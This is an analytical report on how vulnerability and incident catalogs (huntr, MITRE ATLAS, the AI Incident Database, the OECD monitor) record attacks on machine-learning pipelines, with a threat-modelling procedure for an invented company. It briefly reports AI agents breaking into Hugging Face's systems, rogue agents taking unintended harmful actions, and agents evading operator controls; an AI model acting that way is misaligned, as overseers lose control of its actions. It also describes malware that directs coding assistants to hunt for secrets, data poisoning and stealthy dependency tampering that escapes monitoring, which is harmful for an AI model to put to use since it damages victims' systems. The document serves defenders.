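Huntr promised researchers and maintainers access to their past reports until 30 August 2026, and urged them to export anything they wanted to keep. It hasn't announced that it will delete the public report pages, but it guarantees nothing after October, so anyone who cites a page should save a copy and expect the link to fail.

The reports that huntr never processed are harder to replace. Huntr keeps them private to protect the projects, which is reasonable when a flaw has no fix. But people who use the software may never learn of a real flaw whose report was still in the queue on 31 July, unless the maintainer publishes it or somebody else finds it.

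The model file programme remained open, but its future became less certain. In June, Huntr promised ample notice of any change and said it would process every pending report before moving the programme to the new format. By August it had dropped both promises and said only that the programme would stay while Huntr watched the results of the launch.

Palo Alto Networks uses the huntr community's findings in its paid model scanner, and says that many of the threats the scanner detects typically won't appear in the NVD. The company does publish scan results for public models on Hugging Face, rating each model safe, suspicious or unsafe. A rating helps an engineer decide whether to download a model, but it is much less useful than a full report for understanding or fixing the underlying flaw.

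The essential details of flaws with a CVE number should survive. A typical example is CVE-2026-2614, which let an outsider read any file on an MLflow server without logging in. GitLab's advisory explains how a certain kind of request bypassed the file path check, names the fixed version (3.10.0) and links to the corrected code on GitHub. A defender could act on this information even if the link to huntr stops working.

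Some material also survives outside the advisory databases. Vulners, a search service for security flaws, has copied the text of some huntr reports, including one about a Transformers flaw that let a doctored model run code. For others it has only a title, a score and a note that the report is not public. Huntr's blog, which explains flaws in Keras and pickle files, was still readable in August 2026. Protect AI's old monthly summaries are another source. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* covers one summary that listed 32 flaws, a dozen of them critical.

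The missing detail matters most to people who look for the same mistake in other software. Dong and colleagues built a system of AI agents that starts from one published flaw and searches other projects for a similar one. Starting from a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for tuning language models, the system found a matching flaw in a rival tool called ms-swift. Both programs unsafely loaded a model file from a location that a user could supply. In the researchers' main test, 24 of the system's 31 suspected flaws were real. The search depends on knowing how the original flaw works, and 19 of the 251 flaws in their collection already lacked enough public detail.

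A researcher can rebuild part of huntr's list by filtering CVE records for the assigner name "@huntr_ai" and saving the corrected code that each record links to. The rebuilt list will omit flaws that another organization assigned a CVE number, as Google did for the Keras flaw, and valid reports that never received a number.

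## What AI incident databases and confidential reporting add

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor each list far more events than ATLAS. To be listed in either, an event needs only a published account of harm involving AI, not a CVE number or a working demonstration. This brings in many deepfakes but few break-ins at companies that train models. MITRE also runs a confidential scheme for incidents that victims won't discuss in public, and an industry group has proposed another.

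### What the databases call an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the databases differ on how large a part AI must play in an event for it to count.

The AI Incident Database supplied 12 of the 93 threats in the study by Foundjem and colleagues. Its human editors work from published sources that contributors submit, such as news articles and court filings. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event isn't an AI incident. Editors record a hazard that hasn't yet harmed or nearly harmed anyone as an "issue".

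eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) found at least 1,500 incidents there in June 2026, about twice the number that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave. The AI Incident Database describes these as "public incidents", meaning ones that attracted enough notice for the popular or research press to cover them. According to MIT, whose AI risk project publishes a classification of the entries, about half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices.

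The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors AI incidents mostly with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The OECD takes the events with AI-related tags. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary.

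The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD says its monitor held about 14,557 incidents and hazards in April 2026, but it doesn't independently verify the articles behind them. The OECD was still developing a way for outsiders to submit incidents directly.

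The monitor's numbers also change with what journalists choose to cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data to track how attention shifts among 14 themes, including cyberattacks.

AIAAIC, short for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies", is an independent repository with a wider scope than the other two. It includes automated systems that aren't AI and disputes in which nobody has shown any harm. Like the others, it works mainly from public sources, so it has much the same difficulty recording attacks that never become public.

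### Why a breached data store rarely qualifies

If an intruder used a leaked key to copy the insurer's labelled photographs and half-trained models, the theft would fail the AI Incident Database's test, because it would have happened the same way if the storage had held payroll records. Atherton and McGregor exclude a very similar case from the database's scope, in which a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of an ordinary access-control problem. They also warn editors not to accept an event merely because an organisation collected the data for AI training.

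Most tampered dependencies should fail the same test. The attack on Nx, a tool for managing large code repositories, is an exception. According to the AI Incident Database's *Malicious Nx npm Packages Reportedly Weaponize AI Coding Agents for Data Exfiltration*, attackers compromised the automated workflow behind Nx and published harmful versions of it. The malware then reportedly made coding assistants on developers' machines, including Claude Code and Gemini, search for sensitive files, which gave AI a part in the theft. The torchtriton program searched without an AI assistant, so it would probably not qualify under a strict reading of the rules, even though its victims were installing a machine-learning framework.

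Poisoned training data can qualify as an incident, but usually only after the finished model has caused harm. If doctored labels made the insurer's model underpay real claims, customers would lose money and the model's role would be clear. The case would still enter a database only if somebody noticed the errors and published an account of them. Unless an investigator traced the errors to the labels, the entry would describe a faulty pricing model and wouldn't mention an attack.

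Most flaws and tests are also recorded outside the incident databases. The student's report about Kiln would be an issue, because she showed a weakness but there was no victim. An attempted attack on a real target can count as near harm if an outside circumstance stopped it, but Atherton and McGregor don't want editors to treat every blocked probe this way.

The OECD's definition is broader, since it includes indirect harm to property and harm from the development of AI. The main obstacle here is the reliance on news coverage. If a company finds an intruder in its storage, changes the keys and doesn't disclose the breach, there is no story for Event Registry to collect. A published story about a breached cloud account reaches the OECD's classifier only if it carries an AI-related tag, and the journalist may not know that the account held training data.

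### A search for pipeline attacks

On 4 December 2026, a general web index was searched for pipeline attacks recorded in these databases, using the terms "oecd.ai incidents malicious package machine learning library compromised training environment stolen credentials AIM". The search returned eight database entries, six from the OECD's monitor and two from the AI Incident Database. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the eight concerned pipeline attacks, and both were OECD entries about the same attack.

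The attack was on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to an access token that leaked through Trivy, a compromised dependency. The attackers then published releases of LiteLLM containing malware designed to steal credentials. The malware ran when the package was installed, whereas the torchtriton program ran only once someone imported the package.

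The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), dated 24 March, lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as harmful. The OECD classifies the event as an incident because the attackers stole credentials and gained access to cloud and developer environments, which it counts as property harm. A tampered dependency can therefore meet the OECD's definition when the package is well known and the press covers the attack.

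The second entry, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), is dated 11 August. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, which is probably what happened here. Anyone counting entries would count this attack twice. The August entry also gives a figure of 434,000 affected "software pipelines", which are presumably automated build systems rather than ML pipelines specifically.

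The LiteLLM incident counts as a pipeline attack only under a slightly broad definition. Developers use the library mainly to call finished models, and neither entry identifies a victim that was training a model. But the incident affected more than 2,500 organisations, and some of them were very probably training models.

The closest of the rejected entries was the OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), about more than 34 malicious packages aimed at cryptocurrency and AI developers. It could join a broad count as a trap, which would make three entries and two attacks. The Nx attack had no stated connection with model training. Two more entries concerned AI agents already in use:

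- The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) describes imitations of the servers that connect agents to outside tools.
- The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a harmful package that entered a trading program through code that Claude had helped to write.

The last two, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025) and an entry in the AI Incident Database, were warnings about package names that language models invent. None of the eight entries concerned poisoned training data or a breached data store.

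A second search, worded for the AI Incident Database ("malicious package PyPI supply chain attack AI developers stolen credentials"), found no entries there. Neither result is a count of what the databases hold, because a general search index may miss many of their pages. A better way to get a count is to search the AI Incident Database's export, which Atherton and McGregor recommend for bulk searching, and read each candidate entry.

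The LiteLLM attack isn't among the 18 incidents in the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, which came out about four months after the attack. A defender could learn about a recent attack like this one from the OECD's monitor, then get the technical details from PyPI's account.

### MITRE's confidential scheme

A victim who wants to report an attack privately may not know where to go. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, which draws on a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, finds that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw.

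In September 2024, MITRE opened a website called AI Incident Sharing to collect reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit an incident, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the data (MITRE, 2024). MITRE considers a submitter's organisation for membership of that group, which gives companies a reason to take part.

MITRE records incidents in a format based on STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging threat information between security tools. MITRE thinks other defenders will find it especially useful to know about the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. It promises to anonymise the data and share only "sanitized" technical information, but its launch announcements don't explain how it decides what to remove.

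If the scheme worked well, a bank could report a theft from its training storage before the theft became public, and other banks could check for the same intruder. The benefit to everyone else would depend on whether MITRE published some of the reports as case studies. Anonymity would make such cases harder to count, because a reader who doesn't know the victim or the exact date may not be able to tell whether another catalog already lists the attack.

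Sundar (2025) announced another year of work to build on the scheme. It remains unclear whether any submitted report has led to anything public, so the scheme can't yet contribute to a public count of pipeline attacks.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially. Reviewers would examine everything from the model to its supply-chain dependencies, and no single vendor would control the findings.

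NVIDIA presented SAFE mainly as a response to incidents involving AI agents, but its draft principles are broad enough to cover a tampered training library. Two of them would add something that MITRE's launch announcements don't include. The first is prompt notice to any other organisation that an incident affects. If an attacker broke into the outside firm that labels the insurer's photographs, the insurer might hear about it in time to check its labels. The second is the possible publication of reusable tests and detection rules, which could help defenders who never see the confidential reports.

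SAFE's emphasis on near misses is also sensible. A company that catches a malicious package before it runs has no loss to announce and perhaps no flaw to report to CVE, but the package's name and behaviour would help other companies that install the same software. In August, however, SAFE was only a proposal seeking contributions, so it had no searchable collection of reports.

### What NIST plans to change

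NIST Internal Report 8621 resulted from a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Searches for it should include "SI" as well as "AI", because an executive order requires American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. Related guidance would cover training and testing data, models, their supporting infrastructure and the AI supply chain. That is nearly the whole ML pipeline, including the breached data store that the AI Incident Database leaves out.

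NIST also plans to look at what organisations should log, including events in a model's lifecycle and the origin of its components. Such logs could improve later case studies. After a break-in like the one in the Kiln example, a record of who wrote each checkpoint, and when, would help investigators determine whether the intruder had needed the flaw.

ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also wanted contracts to include incident notices, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. These terms would matter a lot to the insurer, which depends on a labelling firm and a cloud provider for records it can't collect itself.

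These are plans for guidance and wouldn't create a public catalog or require a private company to publish anything. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines.

NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices deal with agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. An executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a backdoored model's actions count as instructed under these practices. The practices would therefore not cover a model that misbehaved because an attacker had poisoned its training.

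### How much a disclosure leaves out

Companies that do disclose an incident often omit the facts an analyst needs. Manifold Security, a company that specialises in AI security, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives its figures as of 30 October 2026:

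| Measure | Manifold's figure |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the ledger | 59, from July 2025 to September 2026 |
| Median time from the first harmful action to disclosure | 70 days |
| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24% |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12% |

Companies fully explained the cause of about 14 of the 59 incidents. An analyst would need the root cause to classify a pipeline attack under data, code or storage. If victims of pipeline attacks reveal as little, analysts will have to guess the category from most of their disclosures.

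That comparison is loose because the dataset comes from a vendor and covers agents rather than pipelines. Manifold, a security company, decides what counts as full disclosure and has some interest in showing that disclosures are poor. The companies may also have had good reasons for withholding details, such as an unfixed weakness.

The 70-day median is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out every incident that a company never disclosed, and recent ones that weren't yet public when Manifold compiled its figures. For example, an incident that began on 1 September and took 70 days to disclose would have become public on 10 November, too late for the October count.

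## What the catalogs miss and how selection distorts the shares

Nobody has a complete list of pipeline attacks, so nobody knows exactly what share of them the catalogs contain. But a reader can roughly estimate a catalog's coverage, meaning the fraction of known attacks of a given kind that it holds, by checking it for attacks that became public by some other route.

### Six compromises looked up in ATLAS

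Ultralytics is a library for training image-recognition models, which the insurer might well use to find dents in photographs. In December 2024 attackers abused the project's automated build system and published releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The same year ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern for sabotaging a model's training, though it disputed press reports about the size of the damage. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz) cites the ByteDance case as a sign that such attacks reach commercial companies too.

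The other four compromises date from 2026. Attackers tampered with LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning (a library that organises PyTorch training code) and xinference (a package for running finished models). Security researchers link the LiteLLM and xinference compromises to a campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. In July, according to a commentary in SC Media, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to cybersecurity challenges.

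The ATLAS column below comes from reading all 68 cases in the July 2026 edition. The last two columns show how each catalog's rules apply to the event, not the results of searching its entries.

| Compromise | Date | Asset class | In ATLAS? | Could a package advisory hold it? | Would the AI Incident Database's rules admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Code | No | Yes | Probably not |
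| ByteDance training sabotage | 2024 | Code, probably | No | No | Doubtful |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Code | No | Yes | Probably not |
| PyTorch Lightning | 2026 | Code | No | Yes | Probably not |
| xinference | 2026 | Code | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Storage, probably | No | No | Probably |

ATLAS has none of the six, but MITRE needs time to write a case. In MITRE's data file, the median gap between the attack and the creation of the record was between six and seven months for the seven incidents added after November 2025. The gaps ranged from five weeks, for the alleged copying of Claude, to about a year and a half, for Storm-2139. By that standard, the four attacks from 2026 weren't clearly overdue at the end of July, and a later edition may include them. The omission of Ultralytics and ByteDance is harder to excuse, because both had been public for more than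 a year and a half.

The result also depends on which attacks are on the list. Adding ShadowRay, which became public in 2024 and is in ATLAS, would have produced one hit in seven, or one in three among the attacks that MITRE had had plenty of time to write up.

Six attacks are also too few to estimate coverage precisely. Even if they were a random sample, finding none of them in ATLAS would be compatible with ATLAS covering as many as 39 per cent of such attacks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The sample isn't random, because somebody noticed each attack and made it public, and at least two of the attacks probably belong to one campaign. ATLAS can't contain an attack that has never become public, so its coverage of all pipeline attacks must be lower than its coverage of famous ones.

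Package advisories should do better, since their rules allow four of the six. The insurer's scanner could flag a bad Ultralytics release even though ATLAS has no case about it.

The ByteDance sabotage doesn't fit neatly into any of the three catalogs in the table. It involved no malicious package and, as far as anyone has established, no software flaw that warranted a CVE number. The AI system was the target and harmed no one. The Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, probably qualifies for the AI Incident Database because AI agents carried it out.

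### Victims have reasons to keep quiet

In the SC Media commentary, the co-founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, write that companies are often reluctant to explain what went wrong, especially when doing so could expose them to legal liability or reveal sensitive information. They give no figures, and their business would benefit if companies shared more, but the claim is hard to doubt.

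ATLAS contains some evidence for this in the field that names who reported each incident. In six of the 18 incidents, the reporter is the organisation whose product the attacker abused or altered: Microsoft (twice), PyTorch, Amazon, Anthropic and the identity-checking company ID.me. All six concern products that outsiders could use. Some would have been hard to keep quiet, because Tay's abuse was on Twitter and the malicious torchtriton package was on a public index. Security companies reported another eight. No organisation reported a break-in at its own private training systems in any of the 18.

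It seems more likely that victims don't report such break-ins than that the break-ins are rare, since companies in every other industry suffer them.

Attacks on some asset classes are more likely to go unreported than attacks on others. If an intruder copies an insurer's labelled photographs from a private data store, the insurer may be the only one that ever finds out. A malicious package has many victims, any of whom can report it, and it is on a public registry where security companies can analyze it. Attacks on storage are therefore probably more common, relative to attacks on code, than the ATLAS incidents suggest.

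### Poisoned data leaves fewer traces

Credential theft is easier to detect than a changed label in the insurer's training data. The torchtriton program read hundreds of files and sent them to an outside server, which is behaviour that security tools look for. Use of the stolen keys may also show up later as charges on a victim's cloud bill. When a label is changed, the training job runs as usual and produces a slightly wrong model, which often happens without an attack too.

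Tay is the only pipeline incident in ATLAS that came to light through the behaviour of a model that had learned from hostile data, and Tay was insulting strangers in public. The VirusTotal flood attracted attention because of the number of samples. An attacker who poisoned a model with few samples and caused no conspicuous behaviour would have a good chance of staying out of both the news and the catalogs.

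Evidence of poisoning can also disappear. The AIUC founders point out that investigators may lose the source of an attack on an agent if the web page that carried it later changes. Public datasets made of web addresses have the same problem. An attacker who owns a lapsed domain can serve doctored pictures for a week and then take them down, leaving a victim who didn't keep copies with no evidence.

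Some attacks on code are just as hard to notice. Gao and colleagues describe tampering that exploits the memory space shared by all packages in a running Python program. Any package that the training program imports can read and change the variables of the others. In one of their examples, a small dependency sets PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0. Every later use of that value in the program is then wrong, whichever package the engineer imported first.

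In another example, the engineer's own function calls a function in the compromised package. The compromised function accesses its caller's variables and changes one that was never passed to it. An attacker can hide either trick in compiled code, which reviewers find much harder to read.

An attacker would use the method to weaken a model or switch off one of its defences, not to change pi. The insurer's model might still price ordinary photographs correctly but become much easier to fool with a doctored one. The code doesn't open private files or contact a strange server, so tools that watch for sensitive system calls and unusual network traffic won't detect it.

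Gao and colleagues demonstrated these techniques themselves, so their work is not evidence that criminals have used them. It does mean that the code class contains two very different groups of attacks. Catalogs are fairly good at recording packages that steal passwords, but they would probably miss a package that only made models worse.

Machine-learning projects use a lot of outside code, which gives attackers more places to tamper with them, but there is no sign that more people are checking. Gao and colleagues count 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. They also used a language model to help analyse security discussions in the 50 most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub and in 50 popular projects of other kinds. Both groups discussed supply-chain security sparsely and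 in much the same way. Major frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras did worse than the applications built on them.

None of this proves that data poisoning is common. Many criminals would rather steal a cloud key, which they can use or sell the same day. A poisoner has to wait for the victim to train a model, hope that the bad examples survive cleaning, and then find a way to profit from a model that may never be released. A catalog would list few poisonings whether they were rare or went unnoticed, so readers can't tell from the catalog which explanation is right.

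### Researchers send in what they study

Most exercises in ATLAS come from people whose job is to find new attacks, often for companies that sell defences against them. Zenity, for example, sells security for AI agents, and the contributions to ATLAS that it has publicised concentrate on agents. They include a technique for abusing the interfaces through which programs call AI services. MITRE also credits Zenity with helping to develop the agent techniques in its September 2025 release.

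This is not improper, since people who study agents full-time are well placed to report attacks on them. Zenity also contributed to the case on SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service and was used in a real espionage operation that Microsoft investigated. But the number of catalog entries on a subject still depends partly on how many contributors work on it.

The effect is clear among the 50 exercises. One blog, Embrace the Red, accounts for five of them, more than the number of pipeline incidents in the entire file under the strict count. All five are attacks on finished assistants or agents. Microsoft's teams account for another five. Between them, Microsoft's teams, Palo Alto Networks, Zenity, HiddenLayer, Pillar Security and the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly were involved in 21 of the 50.

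Researchers' exercises also differ from what attackers have been caught doing. The phrase "prompt injection" occurs in the title or description of 20 of the 50 exercises, or 40 per cent, but in only one of the 18 incidents. That incident involved a malware prototype whose injected text failed on every model that Check Point's researchers tried. (The attacker in the Amazon Q case also planted a hostile prompt, though MITRE's description doesn't use the phrase.) Attackers may be using prompt injection often without being caught.

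This bias lowers the pipeline share of all cases. A researcher can test a chatbot in an afternoon with only an account, but can't legally test someone else's training cluster without permission.

### New kinds of attack get in more easily than repeats

An editor who has already published a case about a malicious Python package may see little reason to publish a second. MITRE hasn't announced a policy of leaving out similar cases, but several entries suggest one.

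Five of the 18 incidents have "first" or "novel" in the title, the description or the title of a reference. SesameOp is a "novel backdoor", and one reference for LAMEHUG calls it the first AI-powered malware. The prototype that Check Point found didn't work properly and never sent out the files it collected, but MITRE says it represents a novel class of malware. A criminal who used torchtriton's method again to steal from a thousand engineers would have done much more harm than the prototype, but might have been less likely to get an entry.

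The headlines alone are weak evidence of what MITRE's editors prefer, because security companies like to call their discoveries the first of something anyway. MITRE has also accepted many prompt-injection cases that resemble one another, so it doesn't always reject a case for being repetitive.

MITRE's treatment of long campaigns is better evidence. ShadowRay is one entry, although it had many victims. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at somebody else's expense. Its entry includes a note from April 2025 that the attacks were continuing and that the entry covers only the first report. A year of thefts from many victims therefore counts the same as one researcher's demonstration.

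A catalog that published only the first attack to use each technique would understate a crime more as that crime became more routine. Suppose criminals carried out 100 package compromises using two techniques, and researchers or spies carried out five other attacks using five techniques. The catalog would list two package compromises and five other attacks, so package compromises would make up 29 per cent of its entries but 95 per cent of the attacks.

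Something similar can happen with credit for research. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 report on "AI-Jacking", which is much the same attack as namespace reuse. The ATLAS case on namespace reuse credits Unit 42 and is dated September 2025. A reader who took that as the date the idea first became public would be about two years late.

### Some flaws and targets attract more attention

Bounty hunters look for the flaws that programmes pay for, and under huntr's rules they produced many records about code and almost none about badly guarded storage or poisoned data. Now that the open-source programme has closed, a drop in reports about training tools would be weak evidence that the tools had improved.

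A flaw can also go unreported because people disagree about whether it is one. Anyscale defends the missing password check behind ShadowRay, so its CVE entry is marked "disputed". Oligo's researchers call it a "shadow vulnerability" because static scans, which check software without running it, don't report disputed entries. Engineers who relied on such a scan would have received no warning of the flaw behind the best-documented attack on AI clusters in ATLAS.

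The newer ATLAS cases show that agents now receive much of the attention that pipelines might have had. MITRE's other work has moved in the same direction. According to MITRE (2026), the Secure AI project also developed ways for defenders to rehearse attacks, including code for Caldera, MITRE's attack-simulation tool. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots. A company that rehearses the attacks that come with ready-made code will get better at noticing those attacks and will have more of them to report.

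Not all of this is distortion. Companies have put far more agents to work since 2024, and attackers go where the targets are. If half of all attacks on AI systems involve agents, a catalog should reflect that. But the pipeline share would fall in the same way if attackers had kept the same targets and researchers had switched to studying agents.

### How unequal recording changes a share

A little arithmetic shows how much these biases could matter. Let n be the number of attacks in a class and r the chance that any one of them ends up in the catalog. The observed share of class i is then, on average:

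observed share of class i = nᵢrᵢ / Σ nⱼrⱼ

The numerator is the expected number of entries for class i, and the denominator is the expected number for all classes combined.

Suppose that attackers poison 50 datasets and compromise 50 packages. The catalog's editors learn of 2 per cent of the poisonings and 60 per cent of the package compromises, and write up every case they learn of. These rates are invented for the example.

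| | Attacks | Chance of being recorded | Expected entries | True share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 50 | 2% | 1 | 50% | 3.2% |
| Package compromise | 50 | 60% | 30 | 50% | 96.8% |

Poisoning accounts for half of the attacks but only about 3 per cent of those in the catalog. Its recorded share could easily be even lower. If there are 50 poisonings and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being recorded, there is a 36 per cent chance that the catalog contains none.

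Only the ratio between the recording rates affects the shares. If victims disclosed every kind of attack half as often, both rates would halve and the catalog would shrink to about 15 entries, but poisoning would still make up 3.2 per cent of it on average. Underreporting therefore lowers the totals, but on average it distorts the shares only when it affects one class more than the others.

In principle, a reader who knew how often each class of attack is recorded could correct the shares by dividing each class's entries by its recording rate. Of the four ATLAS incidents in the strict count, one involves data (Tay) and three involve code. The table shows the real share of data attacks that these four entries would imply, depending on how much more likely a code attack is to be recorded.

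| A code attack is this many times as likely to be recorded | Implied share of data attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 91% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because nobody has measured how often data poisoning goes unrecorded, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first finding the unrecorded cases. The entire column also depends on one incident, the Tay chatbot. If Tay is excluded, there are no recorded data incidents, and the estimate is zero at any recording rate.

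The formula assumes that an attack's chance of being recorded doesn't depend on how many similar attacks came before it, and a preference for novelty makes that assumption false. The formula also applies only to incidents. Researchers decide how many exercises to carry out, so there is no natural population of exercises for ATLAS to sample. Even a perfect record of exercises would show only how often researchers' exercises involved storage, not how often criminals attack it.

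### Estimating the attacks that nobody listed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have tags. If a third of the second batch are tagged, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

The same method works in principle for attacks on two lists. If the first list has n₁ attacks, the second has n₂ and m attacks appear on both, the estimated total is:

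N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one catalog lists 40 attacks, another lists 30, and 12 are in both. The first catalog has 12 of the second one's 30 attacks, so its coverage appears to be 40 per cent. If its 40 attacks are 40 per cent of the total, there are 100 in all. The two catalogs contain 58 different attacks between them, which leaves 42 in neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an attack on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Catalogs that copy from one another are not independent. If the editors of the second catalog read the first and add ten attacks they had missed, the second catalog now has 40 entries, 22 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of about 73. The estimate has fallen by 27, although the actual number of attacks has not changed. If one catalog were a complete copy of the other, the formula would imply that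 nothing is missing.

The real catalogs often copy from one another. AVID took many of its early entries from ATLAS. Four ATLAS cases refer to entries in the AI Incident Database: Tay, ProKYC (a tool for making fake identity documents), LLMjacking and the package name that ChatGPT invented. The Tay case also refers to AVID. These links help readers find more detail, but they don't show that two sets of editors found the same attack independently, so several catalogs that agree may all rely on one source.

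Lists can also overlap too much without anybody copying, because an attack that every newspaper covers will probably reach both catalogs and a quiet one will reach neither. The estimate then covers only attacks that are reasonably easy to notice and leaves out the quiet ones, which defenders most want to know about. Because of both copying and uneven publicity, the estimate is usually too low.

The estimate can also be too high if the catalogs cover different things. Three of ATLAS's 18 incidents refer to the AI Incident Database, which has at least 1,500 entries. The formula gives a total of 9,000 from those numbers, but it's unclear what that total would count, since most entries in the AI Incident Database aren't attacks. MITRE also may not have linked to every match.

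The six compromises in the coverage test don't work as a second list either. None is in ATLAS, so m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. A useful estimate would need two lists of incidents that use the same definition of a pipeline attack, cover the same years and come from independent discoveries. The confidential reporting schemes might one day provide one of these lists.

### Were the catalogs ever meant to measure frequency?

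MITRE could fairly reply that ATLAS is meant to teach people how attacks work. For that purpose, one clear account of a malicious dependency is enough, and it makes sense to favor new techniques. Exercises are often better teaching material than incidents because the researcher knows every step and is willing to explain it.

MITRE's own instructions mostly support this. Its advice on setting up an AI red team, added in July 2026, is to use ATLAS to identify what attackers might do, then set priorities by likelihood and by the severity of the effect on the team's own system. Likelihood is a separate judgement, and the advice doesn't include counting case studies to estimate it.

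MITRE compares its confidential incident-sharing scheme with ASIAS, a programme that collects safety data from across American aviation, and hopes the scheme will allow analysis of risk "at scale". Aviation analysts can calculate an accident rate because they have the number of flights as well as the accident reports. Nobody publishes the number of training runs, so even a perfect list of pipeline attacks wouldn't show how likely any particular run is to be attacked.

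So the reply is good, and much of the fault lies with people who calculate percentages from a collection of lessons. But MITRE has encouraged them a little. A MITRE fact sheet describes the contents of the ATLAS website as "real-world reported case studies", without mentioning how many are exercises, and its OpenClaw report recommended using technique maturity as a stand-in for likelihood.

The reply also doesn't excuse every gap. Torchtriton got in because of a confusion between two package sources, while the Ultralytics attackers went through the project's own build system. A team could fix the first problem completely and remain exposed to the second, so the Ultralytics case would teach something that torchtriton doesn't. None of the 68 ATLAS cases describes an employee sabotaging a training run from the inside, as the ByteDance intern did. A catalog that serves as a textbook for people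 who defend training pipelines ought to include his case, even if a sample of attacks could leave it out.

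## Using the catalogs in a threat model of a training pipeline

The procedure below takes attack methods from the catalogs and priorities from the defender's own pipeline.

1. List the pipeline's data, code and storage. For each asset, note every person, account and outside project that can read it, change it or run code on it.
2. Search the catalogs for each asset.
3. Grade each relevant entry as an incident, an exercise or a vulnerability.
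4. Write down the steps of the attack and its preconditions, meaning the things that had to be true for it to work.
5. Check whether those preconditions hold in this pipeline.
6. Rank the threats by exposure (how many people or programs already meet the preconditions), consequence and the attacker's gain. Ignore how often a threat appears in a catalog.
7. Record the release of each catalog and set a date to repeat the search.

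### An invented company's pipeline

Calder Heating is an invented company that sells boiler-repair contracts. Every month it fine-tunes an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, on past complaints and the decisions staff made about them. For each new complaint, the model proposes a refund or a refusal. Staff approve most small refunds without reading the complaint.

The training program uses 214 packages from PyPI, including indirect dependencies. Calder keeps its records and saved models in a cloud object store. Calder uses Ray to distribute training across a cluster that its forecasting team and two contractors also use.

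| Asset | Class | Who can change it or run code on it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint records | Training data | Customers write the complaints, 60 support staff enter the decisions, and 23 accounts can overwrite the exported files | 6 accounts |
| Training program | Code | 8 engineers | 40 developers |
| PyPI packages | Code | Anyone who can publish a release of one of the 214 | Anyone |
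| Cluster | Code | 45 people who can submit jobs | The same 45 |
| Base model | Storage | Whoever controls its address on Hugging Face | Anyone |
| Checkpoints and finished models | Storage | 8 engineers and the training job | The same |

Every team that ever supplied data still has write access to Calder's customer records, a problem the company can find before anyone opens a catalog. Privacy rules made Calder careful about who reads the records, and it removes names and payment details before export, but it was much less careful about who can change them.

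### Searching by asset

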